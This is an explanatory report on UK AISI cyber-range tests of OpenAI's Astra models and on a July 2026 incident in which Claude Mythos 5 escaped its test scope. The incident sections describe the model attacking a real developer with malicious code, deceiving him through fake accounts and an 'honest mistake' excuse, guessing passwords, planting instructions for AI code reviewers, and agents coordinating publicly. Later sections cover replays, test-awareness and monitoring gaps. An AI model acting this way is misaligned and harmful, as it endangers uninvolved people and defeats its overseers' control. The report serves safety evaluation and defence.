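On 1 December 2026 AISI reported that two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy, the hardest cyber range it has built. GPT-6.2 Astra took over the target systems in all 12 of its attempts, and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in all 11 attempts that ran to the end. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Zero Energy is much better secured than The Last Ones and, unlike it, has no planted attack route. The result is the best evidence so far that a model can get through a network whose designers tried to keep it out, but a mistake in the setup and the absence of defenders weaken that evidence.

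### The simulated company

Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does commercially sensitive research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes three administrative domains, one each for the company's corporate, management and research systems. Each domain has its own accounts and administrators. An intruder who takes over the corporate domain may be able to read office files and reset office passwords, but normally cannot control the research systems.

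Other defences make it harder to move within a domain. Staff log in through one central service, which leaves fewer passwords to steal. Administrators do their most sensitive work on a dedicated machine, so a malicious attachment opened on an ordinary desktop doesn't expose an administrator's login. The machines sign or encrypt the traffic between them, so an intruder can't alter it undetected. Endpoint protection software runs automatically on each machine and blocks suspicious programs. The NCSC recommended similar measures to companies in March, but on this network nobody reads the logs.

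AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range. It worked with the American security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The work included threat modelling, in which designers list the attacks someone might try, then check the defences against each one.

SpecterOps, one of the range's builders, announced on 5 November that it had joined OpenAI's partner network and would use OpenAI's cyber models in security work for its customers (SpecterOps, 2026). It therefore had a commercial interest in OpenAI's models looking like capable attackers when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. This probably did not affect the results, since AISI ran the tests, the NCSC checked the design, and GPT-5.6 Sol would probably not have failed every attempt on a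 range built to be easy. Results from other developers' models would be a better check. AISI expects to test some of those models, but so far only OpenAI's have published scores.

### What "no planted route" means

Zero Energy may still have had vulnerabilities, even though AISI did not deliberately leave a way through it. A company network runs a lot of software written by other people, some of which contains flaws that nobody has found. Its designers also make hundreds of decisions about settings and permissions, and two or three that are sensible individually may together let an intruder do something nobody intended. Reviewers can miss these combinations because they only catch the ones they think of.

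According to AISI's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the range is meant to test whether models can discover an attack path as well as exploit it. Unlike in The Last Ones, models had no guarantee that a next step existed.

Leaving out the planted route also makes failures harder to interpret. If all three models had failed, AISI could not have told whether they were too weak or the network had no way through. The two Astra models showed that there was at least one way through, which GPT-5.6 Sol didn't manage to find and follow. However, Zero Energy has no planned sequence of steps to count, as The Last Ones does, so AISI can learn less from a failed run about how close the model came.

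### The task

Each model started on a computer connected to the network and equipped for security testing, but had no login for any of the company's domains. Its goal was to gain administrative control of the Windows machines in the research domain, and it had to prove this by recovering a protected form of the password for that domain's main administrator account. Zorz reports that AISI gave the models only this objective, so they had to work out which machines to attack and in what order.

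The models had no internet access at any point, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). They could not look up recently published flaws or download existing tools. A human attacker would normally do both.

### How reliable the successes were

| Model | Attempts solved | Lower bound on the true success rate | Median time | Median cost per solve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
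| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 78% | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 76% | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | None | None | None |

Twelve successes in a row don't prove that GPT-6.2 Astra would always succeed. The calculation that gave an upper bound from Opus 4.6's ten failures gives a one-sided 95% lower bound for the true success rate, *p*, here:

*p*¹² = 0.05, so *p* = 0.05^(1 ÷ 12) ≈ 0.78.

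For GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes, the bound is 76%.

An unrelated infrastructure fault ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth attempt early. Excluding that attempt is reasonable but may slightly overstate the model's success rate, because a random fault is more likely to interrupt a long run, and the model is having difficulty in the long runs. Counting the twelfth attempt as a failure would reduce the lower bound from 76% to 66%.

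These bounds apply only to Zero Energy. Twelve attempts at one network measure how consistently a model can break into that network, but they give very little evidence about how many other networks it could break into. If Zero Energy were a random choice from all networks with the same level of security, one success in one network would support a 95% lower bound of just 5% on the share that GPT-6.2 Astra could break into. The true share may well be far higher, but to establish that, AISI would need to test more networks rather than make more attempts at Zero Energy.

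The difference between the Astra models and GPT-5.6 Sol, however, is too large to be luck. Even if Sol had made only three attempts, two equally good models would produce twelve successes for one and three failures for the other only about 0.2% of the time. Thesis9 reports AISI's view that Sol might still have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, was not far behind GPT-6 Astra on shorter tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports average success rates on separate challenges of 100% for Astra and 94% for Sol in simulated network attacks, and 100% and 85% in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Small differences like these compound over a long attack, which may be why Sol never finished this one.

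### Time and cost

AISI's fastest run, the best of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 attempts, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. Most of the headlines used these figures, but the model's median run took almost three times as long and cost more than three times as much. Some news stories also contrasted the five hours with the five months AISI spent building the range. Thesis9 rightly objects that this compares building a test with passing it. The useful comparison would be with the time a skilled human team needs to break in.

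There is no figure for how long a human would take on Zero Energy, so the costs can only be compared roughly. At about $1.30 to the pound, $168 is about £130, enough to hire a human attacker at £50 an hour for just over two and a half hours. Anyone seems very unlikely to get through three well-defended domains that quickly, so the model is very probably cheaper, at least in computing costs.

The NCSC's £65 in March paid only for failed attempts, but GPT-6.2 Astra has not failed on Zero Energy, so its cost per attempt equals its cost per success. If its true success rate were as low as 78%, and failures cost as much as successes, the median cost of $168 would imply about $215 per success. An attacker planning many intrusions would need to know the mean cost, which could be higher than the median if a few runs went on for a long time.

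GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, so most of its runs would have fitted within AISI's 100-million-token limit for The Last Ones. At the same average price per token, the $50 run would have used about 22 million tokens. In AISI's earlier analysis, no model had finished The Last Ones, a smaller and much less secure network, on a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

GPT-6.2 Astra cost about $11 per hour and GPT-6 Astra cost about $10. GPT-6.2 Astra was cheaper per solve because it finished in just over a third of the time GPT-6 Astra took.

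An attacker could also pay for speed by starting a dozen runs of GPT-6.2 Astra at once and stopping them all when the first one finished. They might expect to wait about five hours and spend about $600. This would work on a range, where each run can have its own copy of the network. In a real company, all twelve runs would share one network, where they could interfere with each other and would be far easier to notice.

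### Experimental research by the models

AISI reported that both Astra models did "original and experimental security research", which it had not seen in its ranges before. According to Zorz, the models formed hypotheses about how the hardened services worked and designed experiments to test them. They combined what they learned on different systems and built or repaired tools. The research involved communication protocols, operating system internals, and cryptography.

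This differs from the skill that The Last Ones mostly tests. A model that applies known methods can try each weakness on a list of common ones, but the designers of a hardened network have worked through the same list and closed most of the gaps. When a service rejects a request, the model has to work out what the rejection reveals about the service, predict how it would respond to a different request, and try that. Most such experiments fail, so the model also has to keep track of what each failure has ruled out.

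In March the NCSC listed cryptography and long operations among the models' weaknesses. GPT-6.2 Astra used cryptography and knowledge of operating systems in attacks that typically lasted 15 hours. Both weaknesses evidently became much less serious in eight months, at least in OpenAI's best models.

The ability to do research may not be as new as AISI's observation suggests. AISI's earlier ranges had planted routes, so a model that could finish them with ordinary methods didn't need to invent others. Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5 might have done some experimental work on a network that required it. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are some evidence that the ability is recent, because Sol faced the same network as the Astra models. But a model can do research and still fail, so AISI would have to compare what Sol tried with what the Astra models tried to find out whether the ability is new.

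"Original" could also mean either that a technique is new to the whole field or that it is an unusual combination of facts that are all in the model's training data. The distinction may not matter much to a company defending itself. If a model can work out an attack during the intrusion, a defence that recognises only attacks seen before will miss it either way.

### The router misconfiguration

AISI intended the models to start outside the company's internal systems and break in through its outward-facing machines. But the range's router was misconfigured, so the models could make their traffic appear to come from inside the network and reach protected internal services directly. Although they still had no login, AISI said they effectively started from a position of assumed compromise, as though an attacker had already gained a foothold.

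The misconfiguration is the most important caveat to the claim that the models carried out a complete attack. Zero Energy was supposed to include initial access, but the models got past that stage because the range was misconfigured. The 12 successes are therefore evidence about what happens after an intruder gets in, and don't show how often GPT-6.2 Astra could get in.

The comparison with The Last Ones is still fair because AISI gave models initial access there too. Security firms also often begin tests of real companies by assuming the attacker already has access, because a determined attacker can usually find or buy a way in eventually. In one respect, the models were worse off on Zero Energy than a typical intruder, because they had to obtain their first login themselves, while intruders often start with a stolen password.

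The router's misconfiguration was an accident in building the simulation, and it let the models bypass the part of the network that the designers had expected an intruder to attack first. Real companies misconfigure routers too, so the models arguably did what the test required by finding an unplanned weakness. But a company with the same internal defences and a correctly configured router would have been harder to break into, and nobody knows by how much.

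### No security team

The range had automatic endpoint protection, but no people or AI systems watching for an intruder and responding. The lack of active defenders is the most important limitation for predicting attacks on well-run organisations. AISI says the results don't show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or do damage on a live network.

Irregular's tests suggest that a security team would have made a considerable difference. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on tasks that required it to evade detection, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%, although it was much better than Sol at getting through a hardened network. Irregular also concluded that the abilities it observed did not extend to successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". This is consistent with AISI's result for the same model, because the two testers used different targets and Zero Energy was not fully hardened,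 since AISI had turned off some of its protections.

Long attacks give defenders time to notice and respond, so faster models may be harder to stop even if they don't become any stealthier. Suppose a security team has a 10% chance in each hour of noticing the intruder and shutting it out. A 42.6-hour attack, GPT-6 Astra's median, would then avoid being shut out about 1% of the time, a 15.4-hour attack 20% of the time, and one as short as the fastest run 57% of the time. The 10% is made up for illustration, and a real team's chances would vary with the hour and with how noisy the intruder was.

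A security team may not notice an attack. In August, The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) reported on tests in which human experts from CISA, the US government's cyber defence agency, gained high-level control of the networks of two critical infrastructure organisations. Only one organisation's security team detected and contained the initial intrusion. The other detected nothing, so Zero Energy's lack of defenders would have been fairly realistic there.

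### Missing protections and missing clutter

AISI turned off some Windows protections because they did not work well on the virtual machines it uses to build its ranges. One of them, Credential Guard, keeps login secrets in an isolated part of a computer's memory. Without it, an intruder who controls one machine may be able to collect logins that also work on others. If the models' attacks relied on this, Credential Guard would have stopped them or forced the models to find another way. AISI could check by trying the same attacks on physical machines with Credential Guard on.

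The software also had no security updates from September 2026 or later, so by the November tests the Windows machines were missing at least two rounds of Microsoft's monthly fixes. This is probably a minor limitation, because many companies take longer than that to install updates, and the models could not go online to read about the flaws that the newer updates fixed.

Zero Energy is also smaller than most company networks, and it has no cloud services, real users or old equipment. AISI noted that a network run entirely on a company's own premises is now unusual. These differences could make Zero Energy easier or harder to attack than a real company's network. A larger network takes longer to explore, and attacking cloud services would require knowledge that this test didn't. But employees can be tricked into giving away passwords, and a server that nobody has updated for years may be the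 easiest way in. In most companies, these openings would probably help an intruder more than the larger size would hinder one.

The goal was also narrow, since a model finished once it had recovered the administrator's credentials. A spy would still have to find the valuable research and copy it out unnoticed, and a criminal might have to encrypt hundreds of machines and disable the backups. Administrator rights make much of this easier than the earlier steps, but the extra work takes time and gives defenders more chances to detect the attack.

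### Safeguards

AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, as in its earlier tests, and used a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI told The Guardian it then launched the model with tighter safeguards on higher-risk cyber requests and extra vetting for anyone who wanted broader access. Only approved security users can use a more permissive version, and OpenAI continues to monitor them.

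OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 8.5% that got through is an average over many jailbreaks, not an attacker's chance of success on each try. An attacker needs only one jailbreak that works reliably, but it would have to keep working through a 15-hour intrusion while OpenAI's monitoring looks for signs of misuse across conversations.

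The safeguards also apply only to OpenAI's own models. If open-weight models stay only a few months behind, then during 2027 people will be able to run a similarly capable model without any of these safeguards.

### Why the result may understate what the models can do

AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". It expects that better scaffolds, larger budgets or a person guiding the model could improve the results. GPT-6.2 Astra already has a perfect score, so improvement for that model would mean faster and cheaper attacks, or success on harder networks. A better scaffold might turn some of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures into successes.

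Human help may be the most important of the three. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. A skilled person could notice when a model was wasting hours on a dead end, or tell it which systems were likely to have an alarm. People can also do things that the test excluded, such as phoning an employee to get a password.

The caveats still apply, because a better scaffold or a larger budget would not have shown AISI whether the models could get in from outside or how they fare against a security team. In its response the same day, the NCSC also cautioned against taking the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*.

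### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI rates its models' cyber capabilities under its Preparedness Framework. It rated GPT-5.6 Sol and earlier models "High" or lower, but gave GPT-6.2 Astra the top rating, "Critical", at launch in November. OpenAI says a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new end-to-end attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

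AISI says its results support the rating, particularly the second criterion. The models received only a goal and devised new methods. It is more doubtful that the attack was end-to-end, because of the router, and the target was hardened only in some respects. Zero Energy is good evidence for the rating but wouldn't be enough by itself. Still, a developer deciding which safeguards to apply has good reason to act before the evidence is complete, since it would otherwise have to wait for a real attack or a much better test.

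### AISI's next ranges

AISI plans to give the next version of the range two starting points, one outside the network and one inside it, which would fix the problem caused by the misconfiguration. The chance of completing a whole attack is the chance of getting in multiplied by the chance of taking over the network from there. If GPT-6.2 Astra succeeds at least 78% of the time once inside, its overall success rate depends mostly on how often it can get in. With a 20% chance of entry, it would complete between 16% and 20% of its attacks, and a company would gain more from strengthening its outer defences than its internal ones.

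It has become hard to build tests that stay difficult. AISI expected Zero Energy to last, but the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the models "blew through" it the first time AISI used it. Thesis9 reports that AISI has repeatedly revised its forecasts upwards in 2026 and sees no sign that the acceleration is slowing.

If the cyber time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, it slightly more than doubles in the five months AISI takes to build a range like Zero Energy. At the 2.9-month doubling time that AISI's larger token budgets imply, it more than triples. A range designed to be just too hard for the best current model may therefore be solved by a newer one by the time it is ready. Adding active defenders might make a range stay difficult for longer than further hardening would, since evasion is the skill on which GPT-6 Astra had barely improved.

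## The July 2026 test that reached real systems

In July 2026 AISI asked seven AI models to attack simulated networks, and two of them also acted against real people and organisations on the internet. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no real harm from this or the other actions. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had never seen a model act so independently and deceptively in the real world without prompting.

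The test compared a new cyber range with an existing one over 122 runs, including 43 by Mythos 5 and 35 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI counted 19 actions outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took 17 of them across nine runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two in a single run. The other five models took none in their 44 runs.

### How the attack unfolded

Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods and failed, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). It then concluded that the target system got software from GitHub, a website where developers publish and maintain code, and searched there for related projects. It chose one belonging to a developer with no connection to the test. Mythos 5 was attempting a supply-chain attack, in which an intruder tampers with software that the target will later install.

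Mythos 5 got around GitHub's sign-up checks, opened an account, proposed its change to the code and emailed the developer to urge approval. A member of the public became suspicious, opened the code in an isolated environment and warned that it was malicious. Mythos 5 called the problem an "honest mistake" and appeared to fix it, then tried to add the malicious code again and kept going until it ran out of tokens.

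Anthropic examined Mythos 5's other eight runs with unsanctioned actions. In six, the model repeatedly guessed at the evaluation computer's password, and in five it tried to plant instructions for AI tools that review code. One agent posted public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left.

### How AISI found and stopped it

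On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found the malicious code on GitHub. They stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. Later that day AISI disabled access to the tested models for all users and briefed the NCSC and other authorities, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents*. It also worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left and to notify the people they had contacted.

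AISI responded quickly to the alert, but the activity had begun on 25 July. Nobody was watching the agents live, and the alert came from general network monitoring. An agent that had not used Tor might have gone unnoticed for longer. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI has since searched about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour.

### What the setup explains

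AISI deliberately gave the models internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It had also disabled the developers' cyber filters. It did not tell the models what they must not do online, or that they must not deceive people, because such instructions had not seemed necessary for models with alignment training. (Alignment means that a model reliably acts as intended, including within the limits people set for it.)

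Some of the instructions also mistakenly put a network off limits that the models needed for the intended solution. Mythos 5 had these instructions in ten runs and tried to attack the forbidden network in seven. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules, but it doesn't consider this a full explanation, because Mythos 5 also took unsanctioned actions in some runs with correct instructions.

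The comparison with other models suggests that the setup was not the only cause. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. If both models were equally likely to take such actions, a difference this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. That calculation assumes the runs were independent, but agents were reusing each other's accounts. Some of the other models may also have lacked the skill to get as far as Mythos 5 did.

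Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases in which Claude models gained access to outside systems. In all four, the instructions said the model was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it. The false instructions partly excuse those models, but AISI had given Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, and no one had told it that the internet was fake.

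Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines what the behaviour revealed about the model's alignment. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic rated the incident about as serious as an earlier one in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software. Mythos 5 strayed somewhat less from its task at AISI, since it tried permitted methods first.

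### Replaying the attack

On 23 October AISI (2026) published a follow-up, "Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident". Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report the experiments in full in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They replayed the incident from the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit its malicious code.

In long runs, a model continues from a summary of its earlier work. The original summary misleadingly described real people and systems with words such as "persona" and "sim". The researchers replaced these words with neutral ones, then added as many as 16 clarifications stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test and that the model was on the real internet. A simulator with no internet access generated the responses to the model's commands. The researchers ran each model 25 times at each of nine levels,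 from no clarifications to all 16.

The clarifications did not lower Mythos 5's attack rate. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in 25 of 25 runs, which puts its true rate at 89% or more by the same one-sided 95% calculation as for Zero Energy. Yet when the researchers asked it directly, it needed only about four clarifications to conclude from the summary, more often than not, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person.

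Explicitly telling the model not to attack worked much better than giving it information. When the researchers added a section with this order to the summary, Mythos 5 attacked in 3 of 25 runs (12%, with a 95% interval of 4% to 30%). A clear ban in the original instructions would therefore probably have prevented most of these attacks, though not reliably all of them.

The replay starts late in the attack, when a model may be hardest to stop. XenoSpectrum reports that recognising the harm early reduced attacks, but that attacks almost never stopped once they had begun.

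Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning", in which a model favours conclusions that let it finish its task over those the evidence supports. They listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave that the maintainer was simulated. The most common, in 90% of answers, was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human developers keep such a file. Another was that the date was 2026, although this was the correct date. The researchers found no clearly invalid arguments that the maintainer was real. Mythos 5 also answered "simulated" more often as an attack went on.

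Some of these mistakes might come from experience with ordinary tests. Most hacking puzzles, including The Last Ones, have a planted solution, so a model that has tried everything else has some reason to think the next opening it finds is part of the exercise. But this doesn't explain why Mythos 5 continued after reading in the summary that the maintainer was real.

Five of the six other models in the main comparison also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The five were OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Only Opus 5.5 never attacked. The result depends partly on the question, because when the researchers asked instead whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between what they said and did.

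### Results for newer models

AISI also tested eight models on 100 simulated cyber challenges that each began with a summary of failed attempts. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes an earlier use of this method, in September, to test GPT-6 Astra before its release. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the task, and the main reason found in its written reasoning when it did not.

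| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
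| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The 8% for Opus 4.8 is probably too low, because 153 of its 200 runs hit the model's text limit before finishing. GPT-5.5's zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because an attack looked impractical, and it often attacked in the replay, where Mythos 5 had already done the preparation. If only practical obstacles stop a model, a more capable successor may attack more often. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may partly explain why the rate rose from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and again to GPT-6 Astra.

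### When models suspect a test

Anthropic's newer models attacked far less often than Mythos 5, but they also raised the possibility that AISI was testing their alignment far more often. Mythos 5 raised it in only 2% of runs, but when researchers asked afterwards what the task was for, it identified it as an alignment test 45% of the time. Anthropic suggests better training may have contributed to the improvement, while AISI cannot rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognised the test.

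A rough calculation suggests that awareness of being tested is unlikely to explain the whole drop. Suppose that Mythos 5.1 never attacks when it suspects a test, and otherwise attacks 60% of the time, like Mythos 5. It would then have to suspect a test in 99.5% of runs to bring its overall rate down to 0.3%. That is possible, especially if models don't write down all their suspicions, but better training probably accounts for some of the drop. The problem had not gone away, since Mythos 5.1 still attacked in the replay.

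A model may also suspect that its surroundings are fake without thinking that anyone is testing its alignment. GPT-6 Astra said in 89% of runs that the results of its commands were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for the other models. It was right, so its 32% attack rate may overstate how often it would attack real people. AISI therefore left GPT-6 Astra out of the main replay results.

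However, a model can mistake the real world for a simulation. In 0.76% of its internal traffic, where models were doing real work, OpenAI found signs that they suspected a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has described its target as simulated.

### Internet access and isolation

A test without internet access, such as Zero Energy, removes much of what a real attacker uses and may understate what a model could do. But open internet access puts people who never agreed to take part at risk. It can also spoil the results, because agents that share accounts are no longer making separate attempts, and an agent that gets in through a stranger's software project reveals little about the range's own defences.

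*Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), from the American think tank CNAS, describes OpenAI's disclosure in July that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and hacked another company. Isolation failures can be hard to find afterwards. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of its four incidents, but the fourth was in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

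Evaluators could give models a simulated internet instead, but GPT-6 Astra's results show that a capable model may recognise it as fake. They could also allow access to a short list of real sites, though GitHub might well be on that list, since many security tools are published there.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident and strengthened its security with help from the NCSC. By 1 October it could resume most testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Staff must now justify internet access rather than grant it by default. AISI has also added monitoring that can flag or block an agent's actions during a run, and extra checks that the instructions are correct and the intended solution works.

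Australian government guidance from November, *Securing AI testing environments*, similarly advises evaluators not to rely on prompts or a model's own safeguards alone. It recommends limiting each agent's permissions, using login details that staff can quickly revoke, and practising emergency shutdowns.

The choice of what to monitor also matters. In one of Anthropic's own incidents, the company's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable. AISI's July alert came from network traffic, so it didn't depend on the model's reasoning.

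## Threat forecasts and warnings from national cyber agencies

AISI's tests measure what a model can do on a particular simulated network. The NCSC also has to judge what real attackers will do with such models, and how soon. It publishes these forecasts, written by intelligence analysts, as NCSC Assessments. Three, from January 2024, May 2025 and November 2026, deal with AI and hacking.

### How an NCSC Assessment differs from a test

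The NCSC's November 2026 assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, combines classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic material and public sources. These inputs can include AISI test results, reports from companies that have just had a break-in, and intelligence about a foreign spy agency's plans. Analysts can therefore consider questions outside the scope of any cyber range, such as whether criminals who already make money from phishing have any reason to change their methods.

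The drawback is that outsiders can't check the reasoning. AISI publishes the number of attempts and successes, so a reader can calculate how uncertain a success rate is. An Assessment gives a conclusion and a term for its probability. UK government analysts share a fixed scale for these terms, the "probability yardstick" of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment:

| Term | Approximate probability |
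|---|---|
| Remote chance | 5% or less |
| Highly unlikely | 10% to 20% |
| Unlikely | 25% to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | 55% to 75% |
| Highly likely | 80% to 90% |
| Almost certain | 95% or more |

Some of these terms don't mean what a casual reader would expect. An "unlikely" event may have a one in three chance of happening, and a "realistic possibility" has just under an even chance.

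The vaguest judgements tend to get the highest probabilities. The NCSC's May 2025 assessment, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, makes six key judgements, five of which contain the words "almost certainly". One of those five is that AI will continue to make parts of an intrusion more efficient, which could hardly have turned out false. The NCSC considered it only a realistic possibility that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027, even assuming that defences lagged behind or stayed the same.

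### What the NCSC expected in 2024, 2025 and 2026

| Subject | January 2024, two years ahead | May 2025, to 2027 | November 2026 assessment and Annual Review, to 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled attackers | The most capable states are best placed to benefit; advanced uses unlikely before 2025 | Highly likely to use AI to avoid detection and work at scale | China, Russia and other states highly likely to use AI routinely |
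| Criminals | AI likely to add to ransomware by helping criminals gain access | Highly likely to use AI more; skilled criminals will sell AI tools as a service | Highly likely to use AI to work faster and on a larger scale |
| Speed of exploitation | AI highly likely to make it harder to repair flaws in time | Already down to days; almost certain to fall further | AI highly likely to increase attackers' speed |
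| Critical infrastructure | No separate judgement | Increased threat highly likely, especially to poorly secured industrial equipment | Ransomware attack using AI-powered malware highly likely |

The NCSC's January 2024 assessment, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, rated how much AI would help different attackers at each stage of an intrusion. The agency expected novices to gain most in phishing and other deception, though from a low base. It expected minimal uplift for states and organised criminals in moving between machines inside a network, and none for novices.

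That last judgement was sound when the NCSC made it. In November 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet still could not carry out a correct plan for an apprentice-level network task. But by the end of 2025, the best models were getting about a third of the way through The Last Ones. By then, a novice with a working scaffold and a foothold in a weak network could have got some help moving through that network, so "no uplift" was probably out of date before the two-year period ended. The NCSC had assumed no significant breakthrough in transformative AI during the period, and advised keeping that assumption under review.

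By May 2025 the NCSC was more concerned about software flaws. It expected AI to contribute most to finding and exploiting them, and warned that the time between the announcement of a flaw and the first attacks had shrunk to days. It saw only a remote chance that everyone would have AI for defence by 2027, so it predicted a divide between systems that kept pace with AI-assisted attackers and a large proportion that didn't.

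The NCSC's May 2025 assessment correctly predicted how AI tools would spread. The agency expected skilled criminals to focus on getting around models' safeguards and on using AI tools made for penetration testing, in which security professionals attack a system with its owner's permission. It also expected capable open models to lower the barrier for others. In November 2026 the agency reported that attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", software originally written for penetration tests (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). They ran this software with cheap open models or with model access bought from illegal resellers.

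In the November 2026 assessment of what states and criminals will do routinely, the NCSC expects attackers to use AI mainly to speed up existing techniques and apply them more widely, rather than to hand whole attacks to autonomous systems (O'Sullivan, 2026, *National Cyber Security Centre warns of AI-powered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure*). In its Annual Review, published the same day, the NCSC names China as the state best placed to use AI against critical infrastructure and judges that China is highly likely to intend to do so (Constantin, 2026, *NCSC annual review*).

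The forecast of a ransomware attack on infrastructure is the easiest of these to quantify. O'Sullivan gives the period as two years. If the risk is constant over that time, an 80% to 90% chance of at least one attack implies a 55% to 68% chance in the first year. However, a single attack would fulfil the forecast, and "AI-powered malware" might include a program that an ordinary gang wrote with a model's help, so the forecast could easily be right even if AI carried out no attack end to end.

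### Checking the forecast on fully automated attacks

In May 2025 the NCSC judged that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were unlikely to be developed in the period to 2027. Eleven months later, Claude Mythos Preview took over The Last Ones without human help. The attack was end-to-end from initial access onward, but the network was small and weak and had a planted route, so it was not much of a test of an advanced attack. The Zero Energy results are closer to the attacks in the NCSC's forecast, although a misconfigured router let the models bypass the outer defences and no security team was watching. By July 2026, OpenAI's models had also escaped a test environment and hacked another company, apparently without anyone telling them to.

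If "development" means building a system able to carry out such an attack, the forecast was wrong or very nearly wrong by December 2026. But if it means that criminals or spies are carrying out such attacks, the forecast may still hold, and the November 2026 assessment suggests that the NCSC thinks so.

If an event forecast as "unlikely" happened, that would be little reason to doubt the quality of the forecasting. "Unlikely" means a probability of about 30%, so about three in ten such events should happen. A rival forecaster who had called the same event "likely", at about 65%, would have given it only 2.2 times the probability, so one outcome is weak evidence that the rival was better.

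In the assessment's next sentence, which is harder to defend, the NCSC wrote that skilled people "will need to remain in the loop" and gave no probability. A company could reasonably have concluded that the number of skilled attackers would continue to limit the number of advanced attacks. By the end of 2026, AISI had strong evidence that much of an intrusion no longer required skilled people.

### How test results reach official advice

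In its March 2026 post, which included the £65 estimate, the NCSC used AISI's results to argue for ordinary security measures. Ministers gave similar advice in their open letter to business leaders in April, the month AISI reported the first completed attack. The test results mainly changed how urgently the government gave this advice, which would have been just as good if Mythos Preview had failed every attempt.

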